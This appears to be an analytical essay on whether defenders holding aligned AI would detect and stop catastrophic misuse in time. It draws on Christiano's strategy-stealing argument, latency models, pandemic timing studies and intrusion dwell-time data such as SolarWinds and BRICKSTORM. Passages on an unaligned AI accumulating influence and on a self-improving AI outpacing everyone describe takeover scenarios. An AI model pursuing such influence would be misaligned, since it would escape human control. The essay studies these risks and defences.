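# Whether defenders holding aligned AI would act quickly enough against misuse

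## The argument that defenders' AI would stop human misusers

Researchers who study catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) commonly sort them by where the harmful goal comes from. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause serious harm, and the AI does what they ask. For example, a gang might have a model find a way into a hospital's computers, or a terrorist might have one explain how to grow a pathogen. In misalignment, the AI pursues goals that its designers never intended. In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo summarized misuse as humans using AIs to do bad things and misalignment as AIs autonomously deciding to do bad things. He then proposed dropping the distinction, though he said every other speaker at the event relied on it.

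Some people worry less about misuse than about misalignment because they expect a human attacker to face opposition from states and firms, which would probably have better AI and more of it. A misaligned AI might meet no such opposition if the other AI systems of its time were misaligned too. Much of this reasoning is plausible, but it requires the defenders to act before it is too late, and its best-known advocates say little about why they would.

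### Why alignment arms both sides

*Misalignment or misuse* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that catastrophic misuse of artificial general intelligence (AGI), hypothetical AI that outdoes people at virtually all intellectual work, depends on the AGI being fairly well aligned. The paper uses "aligned" in a narrow technical sense, in which an AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want, whether or not what they want is good. Someone who cannot get an AI to follow a long plan reliably cannot use it to seize a country. A defender would likewise be unwise to let an unreliable AI search a power company's network for intruders, so successful alignment research would give both of them a working tool.

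This problem can be avoided, at least in theory. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suppose an AI aligned with some group A. Any members of A can use the AI against people outside A, whose interests have no weight in its goals. But if A includes everyone whose interests matter morally, nobody is left outside, and the concept of alignment alone no longer implies a risk of misuse.

However, A can come under someone else's control. Anyone who holds a model's parameters can use a small amount of further training to overwrite the behaviour its developer instilled. Practically anyone can do this to an open-weight model, whose parameters can be downloaded and run without the developer's supervision. The inventors of constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model supplies the feedback that human raters would otherwise give, admit that the method also makes it easier to train "pernicious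 systems", as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out. So a model that does what its legitimate operators intend may well refuse to help an attacker, but a retrained copy on the attacker's own machines will comply.

### The argument in four steps

Laid out in full, the case for expecting misusers to fail looks like this:

1. Most resources, including money, computing power, skilled staff and the force of law, belong to people and institutions that do not want a catastrophe.
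2. These defenders hold AI at least as capable as the attackers' AI.
3. They will use it in time to prevent the harm.
4. Attempts at catastrophic misuse will therefore usually fail.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give some support to treating misuse as the more tractable danger. They reason that once a sufficiently powerful AI with the goal of disempowering humanity is loose, society by assumption cannot constrain it. Whether a human misuser succeeds, however, depends on how many others have AGI, what other resources the misuser has, and how closely other people are watching.

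Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, drew this conclusion in a January 2024 interview with TIME. Asked what would happen if open release gave attackers an edge over defenders, he first dismissed the danger from the models of the day, citing a RAND study which had found that they gave would-be makers of bioweapons no real help. For future systems, he recommended releasing the technology as widely as possible, so that progress is fast and the bad guys "always trail behind". Then, he said, "it's my good AI against your bad AI." When asked about a person who deliberately builds an AI to dominate others, he likewise said that smarter, good AIs would take it down, much as police and armies do now. Muehlhauser quotes an earlier version, which LeCun described as not serious, in which a narrow AI designed only to destroy a malevolent AI has the same computing resources as its target.

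The TIME interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which open-source AI would take away. LeCun replied that many Americans own very powerful weapons even though the police have a legal monopoly. That is true, but it makes the comparison less comforting, because police often arrive after the shooting. A society can live with that when each crime does limited harm and the threat of punishment deters most other crimes, but much less easily when a single crime could kill millions.

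Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, bases the argument on computing power. In 2024, TIME reported his argument that if everyone has similar generations of models, governments and institutions with more computing power "will be able to check bad actors with less compute". In *The Future is for Everyone*, his essay for Meta of 10 August 2026, he added that defenders will get more intelligence out of the same models because they can run more of them, and that they will sometimes have better models too. In his thought experiment, if only one person had a superintelligent hacker, that person could break into almost anything, but if everybody had one, people would use them to harden every system, and all systems would end up safer than today.

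By the end of 2026 the idea had become common in political commentary. National Review's *Battle of the Bots* (2026) summarises a podcast on which one panellist predicted that AI would leave cybersecurity "mostly solved" and another expected "an endless war". O'Malley (2026) adapted an American gun-rights slogan for his headline, *Only a good guy with an AI can stop a bad guy*.

### Better AI does not settle who wins

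The second of the four steps gets most of the attention, and defenders probably do have the lead it requires, though it may be short. O'Malley notes that Chinese developers have consistently been only months behind American ones, and Zuckerberg calls a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable" because competitors copy innovations so quickly. A lead that short protects defenders only if they use it within those few months.

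A lead in AI also does not guarantee a successful defence. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine arguments from earlier literature for an attacker's advantage in cyber conflict and nine for a defender's, adds forty-eight propositions about the character of such conflict, and examines how each would change as AI advances. It finds that AI strengthens some of these considerations, weakens others and leaves the rest unchanged. Two sides with equal AI could therefore have very different chances of success, depending on the target and the method.

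MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) dissents from the other direction, rejecting the sales pitch that only AI can stop attackers who use AI. MalwareTech is the security researcher who stopped WannaCry, a self-spreading program that locked up computers around the world in 2017. The piece argues that the defences that hold against even the fastest attacks are familiar and don't need AI. If so, the second step matters less than it seems to, and the outcome again depends on when people act, because defenders must have these measures in place before the attack comes.

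Zuckerberg's essay relies in several places on people acting in time, but doesn't argue that they would. He wants AI companies to give governments unfinished versions of new models so that officials can find and patch weaknesses early. He wants regulators to test and approve treatments faster. On biological and chemical weapons, where he thinks history gives little guidance, he would watch for harmful cases and adjust the strategy if they begin to emerge. This last policy is sensible if the early cases are small, but the adjustment comes too late if the first serious case is large.

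### The strategy-stealing assumption

The most careful argument that holding a majority of resources would lead to a good outcome is in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019). The name comes from a proof in game theory that the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins in a symmetrical game where an extra move never hurts, such as noughts and crosses. If the second player had such a strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then copy it. Both would be certain to win, which is impossible.

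Christiano applies the idea to the long-run future. He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over that future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains about as much. The influence is "flexible", meaning useful for many different goals, as money or territory is. In his example, humans control 99% of resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. The humans can split into 99 coalitions with 1% each, and every coalition can copy the AI's strategy. Each of the 100 equal players can then expect 1% of the eventual influence, so the human coalitions together can expect 99%.

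Christiano was writing about unaligned AI, and only part of his argument applies to human misusers. One part that applies rather well is his point about alignment. He regards solving it as critical because an unaligned AI would otherwise have better thinking available to it than humans would. A human misuser lacks that advantage, because the attacker's AI must follow instructions for the plan to work, and defenders can use the same methods to make their own AI follow instructions.

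The analogy fails because copying is an answer to a rival who wants influence, as everyone else does, but not to one who wants to destroy. If a small group releases an engineered virus, 99 other groups that could release their own viruses offer no protection. The 99% is also an expected value, so it is equally consistent with the minority being sure to end up with 1% of the influence and with the minority having a 1% chance of permanently taking everything. Someone worried about catastrophe will not consider those two equivalent.

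Christiano ends the example by remarking that in practice the majority could do better than its 99%, for instance by coordinating to shut down any unaligned AI systems. This would let the majority stop a minority without imitating it. Against destructive misuse, the argument depends almost entirely on this possibility, because copying no longer applies, and it works only if the majority acts in time. Holding 99% of the world's resources doesn't guarantee that the majority will find out there is something to shut down, agree to do it, and reach the right machines or people while stopping them still helps.

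In the discussion under the post, Christiano explained that he meant the assumption to be adopted for the sake of argument, and the post lists reasons why a minority might have strategies that a majority cannot copy. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his proposals, gave urgent situations as one example of where it could fail. Dai also argued that an AI that defers to its users will respect their mistakes and lose ground to rivals that exploit those mistakes. Christiano answered that he has in mind users who want their AI to gather flexible influence on their behalf and keep them in control of it, so that the AI can handle the strategy. This addresses defenders who give poor instructions, but those who have not yet given any are a harder case, because an AI that waits for permission can act only once someone grants it.

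### Weak attackers and powerful ones

Two quite different dangers go by the name of misuse, and the four steps fare differently against each.

One concern is that AI gives weak actors a destructive capability they previously lacked. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made a serious attempt to produce biological weapons and failed; a similar group with a capable AI might succeed. The first two steps of the argument look sound here, because a cult has a tiny share of the world's resources and probably worse AI than a government. Developers can also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, or leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. The difficulty is that stopping attacks usually may not be enough. If each attempt has a 99% chance of failing, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is about 63%. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that if safeguards on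 AGI stay porous and enough people use it, someone with bad motives will eventually get through. People's safety then depends on how quickly somebody contains the successful attack.

The other danger is that people who are already powerful use AI to gain much more power. A head of government might use it to cancel elections and watch every opponent, or the head of an AI company might use it to seize control of a state. Refusal training offers little protection against someone with the authority to have it removed. The philosopher Simon Friederich, whom Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote, warns that people with a near-monopoly on aligned AGI could have power "far superior to that provided by any technology today". The first two steps of the argument are then in doubt from the start, because the misuser may command the police, army or data centres that are supposed to provide the defence.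 Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, made this point against Zuckerberg in 2024, telling TIME that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent".

Zuckerberg's essay addresses government tyranny by proposing to distribute superintelligence so widely that individuals can check the state. This conflicts somewhat with his proposal to give governments early access to new models, which would help an honest government fight terrorists but would also help a dishonest one act against its citizens. He also concedes that an AI able to improve itself might get a hundred times as much intelligence from the same electricity. Its effective computing power could then exceed everyone else's combined, even if it ran on only a fraction of the world's hardware. Whoever directed such a system would not need to start with a majority of any resource, and everyone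 else would have to notice and act while they were still ahead.

### The response premise

The argument therefore depends on its third step more than its advocates have acknowledged. This step, the response premise, is the claim that defenders with aligned AI would detect misuse and respond decisively before the harm was done. It has five parts. Someone on the defending side has to find out about the attack. Someone with authority has to decide to respond, often on incomplete evidence. The remedy, such as a software fix or a vaccine, has to be working where it is needed. The law has to permit the defender to take the necessary steps, which may involve other people's computers or laboratories. And the defender has to have the AI that the argument assumes, and permission to use it, when the need arises.

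Preparation can shorten most of these, and a well-run state will probably do well on several at once. But all five have to hold for the same attack. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only about 59% of the time.

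## What counts as responding in time

Three of the five parts of the response premise take time directly: detection, decision and repair. The law and access to AI matter mainly through their effect on these three, because a defender who has to wait for a warrant or for a model will decide or act later. A defender responds in time if

detection latency + decision latency + deployment latency < harm window.

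Detection latency is the time from the start of an attack until a defender knows of it. Decision latency is the time from a usable warning until someone with authority orders a response. Deployment latency is the time from that order until the remedy is working where it is needed. The harm window is the time from the start of the attack until the harm can no longer be prevented or reversed.

Suppose that intruders need ten days inside a power company's network before they can black out a city. If the company takes four days to notice them, spends three debating its response and needs two more to remove them, it finishes with a day to spare. If the debate takes five days, the company finishes a day too late to prevent the blackout, even though it detected the intruders just as quickly. Stages can also overlap, for instance when engineers start on a fix before anyone orders it, which shortens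 the total time.

### From burglar alarms to game theory

The condition is older than computer security. Betts (1990), in *Intrusion Detection Misconception*, advised security managers to work out how long a response takes and how long each layer of defence delays an intruder. The security writer Winn Schwartau applied the same reasoning to networks with the formula P > D + R, which means that a barrier's protection time must exceed the time to detect an attack plus the time to react. In his example, a jeweller's window provides no protection time because one hammer blow breaks it. The alarm goes off within a second and the robbers count on two minutes before the police arrive, so the stock is exposed for 121 seconds. The owner then has to work out how much they can take in that time.

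Schwartau does the same calculation for a company whose software detects an intruder in ten seconds. Alerting the staff takes two minutes, getting someone to a keyboard takes five and the repair takes two, for a total of nine minutes and ten seconds. Detection takes less than 2% of that time. He adds that the alert alone sometimes takes 64 hours, the time from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday.

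*When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) opens with the February 2014 hijacking of an Ethiopian Airlines flight to Rome by its co-pilot, who told ground control what he had done. The plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. without a Swiss Air Force escort, because the air force did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays.

They then turn Schwartau's rule into a game. An attacker tries to take over a computer system at regular intervals of length A, and the defender checks it at intervals of length C. The defender can notice only completed takeovers, and needs a time d to detect one and a time r to reverse it. If the checks are frequent enough, the defender controls the system for this fraction of the time:

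(A − C/2 − d − r) / A

After each takeover, the attacker keeps the system for half a checking interval on average, plus the time the defender takes to detect the attack and react. If an attack comes every 100 days, the defender checks every 10 days, and detection and reaction take five days each, the defender is in control 85% of the time. This share does not depend on how long it takes to break in, so Farhang and Grossklags conclude that a defender who checks this often should concentrate on detecting and reacting faster.

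That conclusion assumes that nobody can catch an attack in progress, which isn't true when the jeweller has an alarm. It also fits an attacker who wants to use a system for as long as possible. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), which adds disloyal insiders to a related game, likewise measures the average time that the defender keeps control. Someone worried about catastrophe needs a different measure, because an attacker who needs only an afternoon can succeed even if the defender keeps control for 85% of the year.

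### Why a good average is not enough

If ten attacks each have a harm window of ten days, and defenders stop nine of them after one day and the last after 60, the average response time is 6.9 days. That average is inside the window, yet one attack has succeeded completely. Real delays are also uneven. Among 150 computer break-ins with exact discovery times, Farhang and Grossklags found that discovery took an average of 198 days, although victims discovered about 72% of the break-ins sooner than that and the slowest discovery took six years.

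Averages are even more misleading when the harm grows exponentially. Suppose two outbreaks double every three days, and health officials respond to one immediately and to the other two weeks late. The average delay is a week, in which an outbreak grows about fivefold. But the second outbreak has grown to 25 times its original size by the time officials respond, so the average growth is about thirteenfold.

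Chance alone can make some outbreaks spread faster than average. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) simulated 100 outbreaks of a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. The worm was similar to Code-Red, which infected almost 360,000 machines in 2001. After four hours it had reached 55% of the vulnerable machines on average, but they had to allow for 80% to cover 95 of the 100 outbreaks, because some worms happened to find many victims early. They concluded that "designing for the average case is inadvisable" and instead tested defences against the 95th percentile, a standard that a defence can meet while still failing in one outbreak in twenty.

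Attackers who can choose will also look for the slowest defender among those worth attacking. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes "trailing-edge organizations" that rely on old software, employ few security staff and install fixes slowly. It cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Murphy and Stone argue that many such firms have escaped so far because skilled attackers are scarce and have better targets, but AI makes each additional attack cheaper. A slow response could endanger far more people at a city's water company than at a bakery.

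The same problem arises with disease. Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues (2023) point out in *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* that a pathogen a well-prepared country could contain may spread uncontrollably in countries short of money or organisation. There it can evolve to spread more easily and eventually overcome the defences of even the best-prepared countries.

### What a delay costs

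The cost of a delay depends on how the harm accumulates, as three invented cases illustrate.

In the first, an outbreak doubles every three days and nothing slows it. A response that comes a week late, or 7/3 doublings, faces an outbreak 2 to the power 7/3, or about five, times as large. *Mechanics of Pandemics* (Contreras, Dönges and colleagues, 2026) states that a response k rounds of infection late has to control an outbreak about R to the power k times larger, where R is the number of people each patient infects. *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility* (Steinegger, Granell and colleagues, 2023) states that delaying a country's whole response by one doubling time doubles infections, hospital admissions and deaths.

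Three days is a realistic figure. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in control of Covid-19*, estimated that cases in European countries doubled about that often before restrictions began. But models of what would have happened if governments had acted earlier or later mostly give smaller effects than fivefold:

| Country | Change in timing | Modelled effect |
|---|---|---|
| England | Distancing and lockdown one week earlier | Confirmed cases fall by 74%, a factor of 3.9 |
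| England | Lockdown alone one week earlier | Deaths fall from 48,600 to 25,600, a factor of 1.9 |
| England | Lockdown alone one week later | Deaths rise from 48,600 to 132,800, a factor of 2.7 |
| Germany | Distancing five days earlier or later | Total cases change at least threefold |

The first row comes from *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* and the next two from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. The German result, from Dehning and colleagues as reported in *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, is close to the 3.2 that a three-day doubling time implies. The English figures are smaller, probably because people were already being cautious on their own. Steinegger and colleagues found that travel in Spain was already falling five days before the national lockdown,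 so moving the official date would shift only part of the response. A factor of five is therefore somewhat high for a week's delay in England, but even the lowest estimate is nearly a doubling.

Growing harm has no obvious point at which a response comes too late, so someone has to choose a limit. An outbreak that starts with 100 cases and doubles every three days reaches a million cases in about 40 days and 100 million in about 60. Tolerating a hundred times as many cases would therefore give a society only about 20 more days to respond. Pellis and colleagues likewise calculated that doubling a region's hospital capacity would add just three days.

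Defenders may have only minutes to respond to a computer worm. The Slammer worm of 2003 at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to *Global Spread of Infectious Diseases*, and infected 75,000 machines in under half an hour. At that initial rate, a one-minute delay would multiply the number of infected machines by about 130.

In the second case, thieves copy a company's designs in six hours, and the company takes four days to notice them, decide what to do and shut them out. Even if the company cut the four days to one, the thieves would still have all the designs. The company could only limit the consequences, perhaps by changing stolen passwords or warning customers. There is little evidence on real thefts. Farhang and Grossklags found only four incidents with exact times for both the theft and its discovery, and in all four the data was gone before the victim discovered the theft.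 In one, the thieves took two days and the victim took 15 to find out.

In the third, foreign spies read a ministry's email for 18 months to learn its position before trade talks. If the ministry discovered them after ten months and took two more to expel them, it would lose a year of correspondence but could still change its position before the talks began. A dwell time that would be disastrous in a theft may therefore be tolerable in espionage. The ministry cannot rely on this, however, because spies who can read its files may also be able to delete them, and it would then have much less time to respond.

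### Speed or stealth

An attacker can keep defenders from responding in time by acting fast, which leaves less time before the harm occurs, or by hiding, which delays detection. Gopal and colleagues describe a pandemic of each type. In their "Wildfire" scenario, a highly lethal disease spreads so quickly that essential workers die or stay at home. Everyone knows about the attack almost at once, but getting a remedy to people is difficult. The Omicron variant of COVID-19 infected about a quarter of North Americans and half of Europeans within 100 days of its detection. COVID-19 vaccines took 586 days to reach a billion people, and an ambitious American plan aims to make vaccines widely available in 130 days. In the "Stealth" scenario, the infection causes few symptoms for years. Researchers might have time to find a treatment, but only if somebody notices the disease early.

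*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) gives two examples from computer sabotage. Stuxnet, a worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, stayed hidden for 17 months, partly by preventing the control panel from showing what was happening. An Iranian attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco spread to 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed promptly and cleaned up within four days.

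Speed and stealth usually conflict, because rapid spread leaves traces. Shakkottai and Srikant note in *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* that an infected computer tends to open new connections at an unusually high rate, which can reveal the worm. But an attacker can prepare quietly and then strike suddenly. Code-Red's author programmed it to stop spreading at a set time and begin attacking certain websites. If defenders notice only the attack phase, most of the harm window has already passed.

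Gopal and colleagues suggest that laboratories could detect a pandemic much sooner by regularly sequencing the genetic material in wastewater from aircraft and travel hubs. Even a pathogen that causes no symptoms must multiply to become a pandemic, so laboratories could spot its sequence growing exponentially. They are less hopeful about the decision to respond, since elected officials would have to order costly measures while nobody was in hospital.

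Attackers also choose when to strike. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, a method of attack has one chance of remaining usable if the attacker uses it (its "stealth") and another if the attacker holds it back (its "persistence"). In one example, a die roll sets the stakes each year, and using a method halves its chance of remaining usable. The attacker should use a method whatever the roll if it has a 10% chance of lasting the year unused, but should wait for a four or higher if it is certain to last. Terrorists who always want to do as much harm as possible have little reason to wait, but a state may save its best methods for a war. Defenders would then face those methods while busy with other emergencies, so response times from quiet years may underestimate how long a response would take.

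### Preparation as a substitute for speed

Contreras and colleagues argue that measures introduced only after an outbreak is detected inherently come too late. Preparation can lengthen the harm window, so the same delay does less damage. Works in Progress' *Pandemic prevention as fire fighting* compares this with fire safety, which relies on prevention, detection and passive protection as well as firefighters.

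Clean indoor air, for example, gives defenders more time to respond. If ventilation and germicidal lamps slow an outbreak so that it doubles every six days instead of every three, it grows 2.2-fold during a week's delay instead of fivefold. If cleaner air reduces the number of people each patient infects to below one, the outbreak shrinks without any emergency order. Hardened software also gives defenders more time by making each break-in slower or impossible, and separate networks limit how far an intruder can go. Saudi Aramco's critical systems escaped the Iranian attack because they were on isolated networks. Backups allow defenders to recover deleted files but don't remedy the theft of data.

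Other preparations save time on the response itself. A stockpile removes manufacturing time from deployment latency. Gopal and colleagues want countries to store protective equipment for the workers who provide food, water, power and law enforcement, sign delivery contracts in advance and, if possible, obtain legal permission for medical testing beforehand. Schwartau recommends that companies agree on a list of reactions, so that under condition A an administrator takes action B before calling management. Such preauthorisation can reduce decision latency almost to zero.

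Moore and colleagues note that developing and testing a software fix usually takes days, which is too slow to stop a fast worm, and that it took sixteen days for most machines vulnerable to the Code-Red worm to get one. They therefore recommend containment, in which network equipment blocks the worm's traffic, but find that it has to start automatically within minutes and cover nearly all internet paths. *Reaction times*, from the internet-measurement group CAIDA, reports that to keep one simulated worm to 10% of vulnerable machines after a day, defenders have less than 25 minutes to respond if they block the addresses of infected machines, but up to three hours if they block messages containing the worm's code. Blocking addresses leaves less time because the list needs constant updating as the worm spreads, whereas one description of the code can cover every copy.

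How the fix is delivered also matters. Shakkottai and Srikant calculate that a worm like Code-Red would infect most of its potential victims in about seven hours. If a fixed number of servers handed out the fix, some 200,000 machines would be infected by then, even if each server worked 300 times as fast as the worm. If every repaired machine passed the fix on at only twice the worm's speed, infections would peak at around a thousand and end in about five hours. A fix that spreads exponentially can therefore catch up with an exponential attack, provided it starts early and spreads faster.

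Preparation has limits. Automatic blocking can cut off uninfected computers by mistake, and a remedy prepared for one attack may fail against another. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an isolated test in which an AI-driven worm reached about 62% of 33 machines in a week. The worm adapts its method to each target, so fixing a single flaw would not stop it. Somebody must also decide to pay for the lamps, the stockpile or the backups before there is an emergency, and officials who delay that decision may leave their successors too little time.

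### Preventing, containing and recovering

Whether a response was in time also depends on what defenders hoped to achieve. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces misuse from the use of an AI system to an initial harm and then to its wider impact. In its example, a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails and obtains secret files from an arms manufacturer. The wider impact comes later, if a foreign state buys the files and copies the weapon. The manufacturer can train staff to recognise such emails, and it can also keep false documents among the real ones to make the stolen files less useful to a buyer.

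Defenders prevent an attack if their remedy works before the first harm occurs. They contain it if they keep the harm within a chosen limit, and they recover if they can restore what was lost. A response may come too late for prevention but still in time for recovery. Iran did not detect Stuxnet for 17 months, and the worm disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at the plant it targeted. Yet Axelrod and Iliev report that Iran seems to have repaired the damage within two months of the attack, and that the attack probably delayed its nuclear programme by only about six months.

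Containing an attack counts as responding in time if the harm stays well below a catastrophe, because the argument's conclusion is only that attempts at catastrophic misuse will usually fail. An attack that closed ten hospitals for a week would be a serious crime, but it would not refute the argument. Read literally, the response premise sets a stricter standard than the argument needs, since it requires defenders to act "before the harm was done", which no defender can do every time. Recovery alone is too weak a standard, because a country might eventually rebuild after a deliberate pandemic killed a tenth of its people, but the attack would not have failed.

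The relevant harm window therefore ends when a catastrophe becomes unavoidable, which may be before anyone can see it. Pellis and colleagues found that after Britain asked people with COVID-19 symptoms to isolate on 13 March 2020, daily confirmed cases kept growing for nine days and rose about eightfold. Most of the people confirmed as cases in those nine days were probably already infected when the advice was issued. A government that waits until daily cases reach the most it can tolerate will act about three doublings too late.

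## How long attacks go undetected

It is hard to measure how long attacks go undetected, because investigators have to work out afterwards when an attack began, which they cannot do for attacks that nobody has found. The best figures are for computer intrusions, which security firms have investigated in large numbers. Deliberate releases of disease are so rare that estimates have to start from the methods laboratories would use to detect one.

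### Days for extortion, months for espionage

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the yearly report on break-ins investigated by Google's security firm Mandiant, draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations carried out in 2025. The median dwell time, the number of days an intruder is inside a network before being detected, was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024.

Spies and extortionists behave so differently that few victims face a "typical" intruder. The median time before detection was 122 days for espionage, and the same for North Koreans who take remote computing jobs under false names to earn money for their government. Extortionists have no reason to stay hidden for long. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025) gives a median of five days for the 2024 cases in which the attackers themselves told the victim, usually in a ransom note.

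Some gangs also specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to others. According to Kutscher, the median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, mainly because the first gang now often installs the second gang's tools itself. The second gang does not always start work at once. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a case in which the second gang became active about 70 minutes after the first infection and later destroyed the victim's backups and locked its servers. The company's best chance to stop the attack was in those 70 minutes, when it could have seen only a minor infection on one machine.

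According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the victim's own staff or software found the first evidence of the attack in 52% of the 2025 cases, up from 43% a year earlier. An outside body, such as the police or a security company, told the victim in 34% of cases, and the attacker did so in 14%. In cases involving ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, the attacker told the victim 44% of the time, after the attack had largely succeeded.

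The longest dwell times in the report involved BRICKSTORM, a back door that suspected Chinese spies installed at American law firms, software providers and technology companies. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) found that the spies went undetected for 393 days on average. This is a mean, which a few very long cases may have raised, so it is not directly comparable with the median of 122 days for espionage in general.

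The spies stayed hidden by working where nobody was monitoring. Companies usually install monitoring software on laptops and servers, but network appliances, such as the boxes that connect remote staff to the office, often cannot run it. Many companies don't even have a full list of these appliances. The spies put BRICKSTORM on them and logged in to other systems with genuine passwords. In at least two cases they copied entire servers and never switched the copies on, so the security software inside did not run. Yoder and colleagues also found that, after one victim began investigating, the spies installed a version of BRICKSTORM with a timer that kept it silent until a date months ahead.

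### Why the long fall flatters defenders

The longer trend looks much more encouraging. Mandiant's median time before detection was 416 days in 2011 and 146 days in 2015. Even after the recent rise, it is about a tenth of the 2015 figure.

| Year | Median dwell time, all intrusions (days) | Median where the victim found the intruder itself (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 146 | 56 |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 |
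| 2020 | 24 | 12 |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 |
| 2025 | 14 | about 9 |

Part of this fall reflects a change in the attackers. Suppose a firm investigates five espionage cases one year, which went undetected for between 100 and 140 days, with a median of 120. The next year it investigates five more espionage cases with the same durations, and six ransomware cases in which the ransom note arrived after five days. The median drops from 120 days to five, even though the espionage took just as long to detect.

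The same effect can push the median up. Ransomware made up 21% of Mandiant's cases in 2024 and, as Help Net Security reports, 13% in 2025. Over the same period, the share of attacking groups engaged in espionage doubled from 8% to 16%. Mandiant attributes the rise in the median from 11 to 14 days largely to espionage and the North Korean workers. Defenders may therefore have been no slower in 2025 than in 2024. They may even have been better at uncovering old intrusions, which raises the median.

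The right-hand column of the table is a fairer guide to progress, because Mandiant counts a ransom note as notification from outside. There, dwell time fell about sixfold between 2015 and 2025, compared with tenfold for all intrusions. Even this probably overstates the improvement somewhat, since the column still includes victims who noticed a ransomware attack on their own. But intrusions lasting more than six months also fell from 32% of Mandiant's cases in 2018 to 13% in 2024. Defenders seem to have become faster, though by less than the tenfold fall suggests.

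More seriously, the statistics leave out undetected intrusions. An intrusion that began in 2025 and is found in 2027 will count towards the figures for 2027. Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* reports that Google expected companies to keep finding traces of the BRICKSTORM campaign for at least two more years. The median for espionage therefore covers only spies who were caught, and probably leaves out the most skilful ones.

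Investigators may also date a break-in too late. Companies commonly keep records of network activity for 90 days. If the earliest surviving trace is from the intruder's second month, the measured dwell time will be a month too short. By the time companies discovered BRICKSTORM, the records of the original break-in had often expired, and Yoder and colleagues frequently could not tell how the spies had got in. Mandiant could not establish the entry point in 34% of all its 2024 cases.

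Finally, the figures cover organisations that called in a specialist firm, or at least had reason to. A small water company with one computer technician may never discover an intruder, or may wipe the machine and carry on. Almost all the attackers were also people using familiar methods. Kutscher attributes most breaches in 2025 to human and systemic failures rather than directly to AI. The figures therefore mainly show how long conventional attacks go undetected, which provides a baseline for judging misuse of AI.

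### How FireEye found the SolarWinds intruders

The SolarWinds intrusion, discovered in 2020, shows that defenders can collect evidence of an attack without knowing that it happened. SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to manage their networks. *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, dates the break-in to as early as January 2019. The intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, first inserted harmless test code into Orion. From February 2020 they added a back door, which SolarWinds unknowingly sent to customers in updates available from late March to early June.

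The back door stayed dormant for about two weeks after a customer installed it, and then sent information about the customer to the intruders. Nearly 18,000 customers could have received it. The intruders chose fewer than 100 of them for further spying, according to SolarWinds, and nine federal agencies were among the victims. Choosing so few targets made the intruders harder to find, because most infected networks showed little sign of anything wrong.

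In late May 2020, while the updates were still available, the US Department of Justice nevertheless noticed that a server running a trial copy of Orion had been contacting an unfamiliar machine on the internet, according to a WIRED investigation quoted in Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (2023). The department brought in Mandiant and Microsoft. SolarWinds' engineers looked for a flaw in their code and found none. In August, the department bought Orion, apparently satisfied that the danger had passed, according to the WIRED account quoted by ReversingLabs.

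A second warning came on 29 September, when the security company Palo Alto Networks saw its own Orion server contact one of the intruders' addresses. On 5 October the intruders tried to install another program on the server, and the company's software blocked it immediately. This was a success for Palo Alto Networks, but two more months passed before the public learned that the intruders were getting in through Orion.

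FireEye, the security company that owned Mandiant at the time, made the discovery that mattered. Its chief executive described it to Congress in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (Mandia, 2021). In late November, an alert showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Employees often do this when a popular phone comes out, so a busy analyst could easily have dismissed the alert. FireEye's staff asked the employee, who had not registered a new phone.

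More than 100 people then worked on the case almost around the clock. FireEye, whose business was catching intruders, announced the intrusion on 8 December, before it knew how the intruders had entered. After running out of other leads, its analysts took apart the whole Orion program and found the back door. They told SolarWinds on 12 December and the next day published instructions for detecting the back door. By then the intruders had spent several months inside FireEye's network, according to Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Attackers Lurked for 'Several Months' in FireEye's Network*.

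The attack thus went undetected for about eight months after the first infected updates, or almost two years after the break-in at SolarWinds. At least the last six months came after the Justice Department had seen suspicious traffic. Better sensors would not have shortened that delay, because the existing ones had worked, but nobody had connected the odd server in Washington with similar oddities elsewhere.

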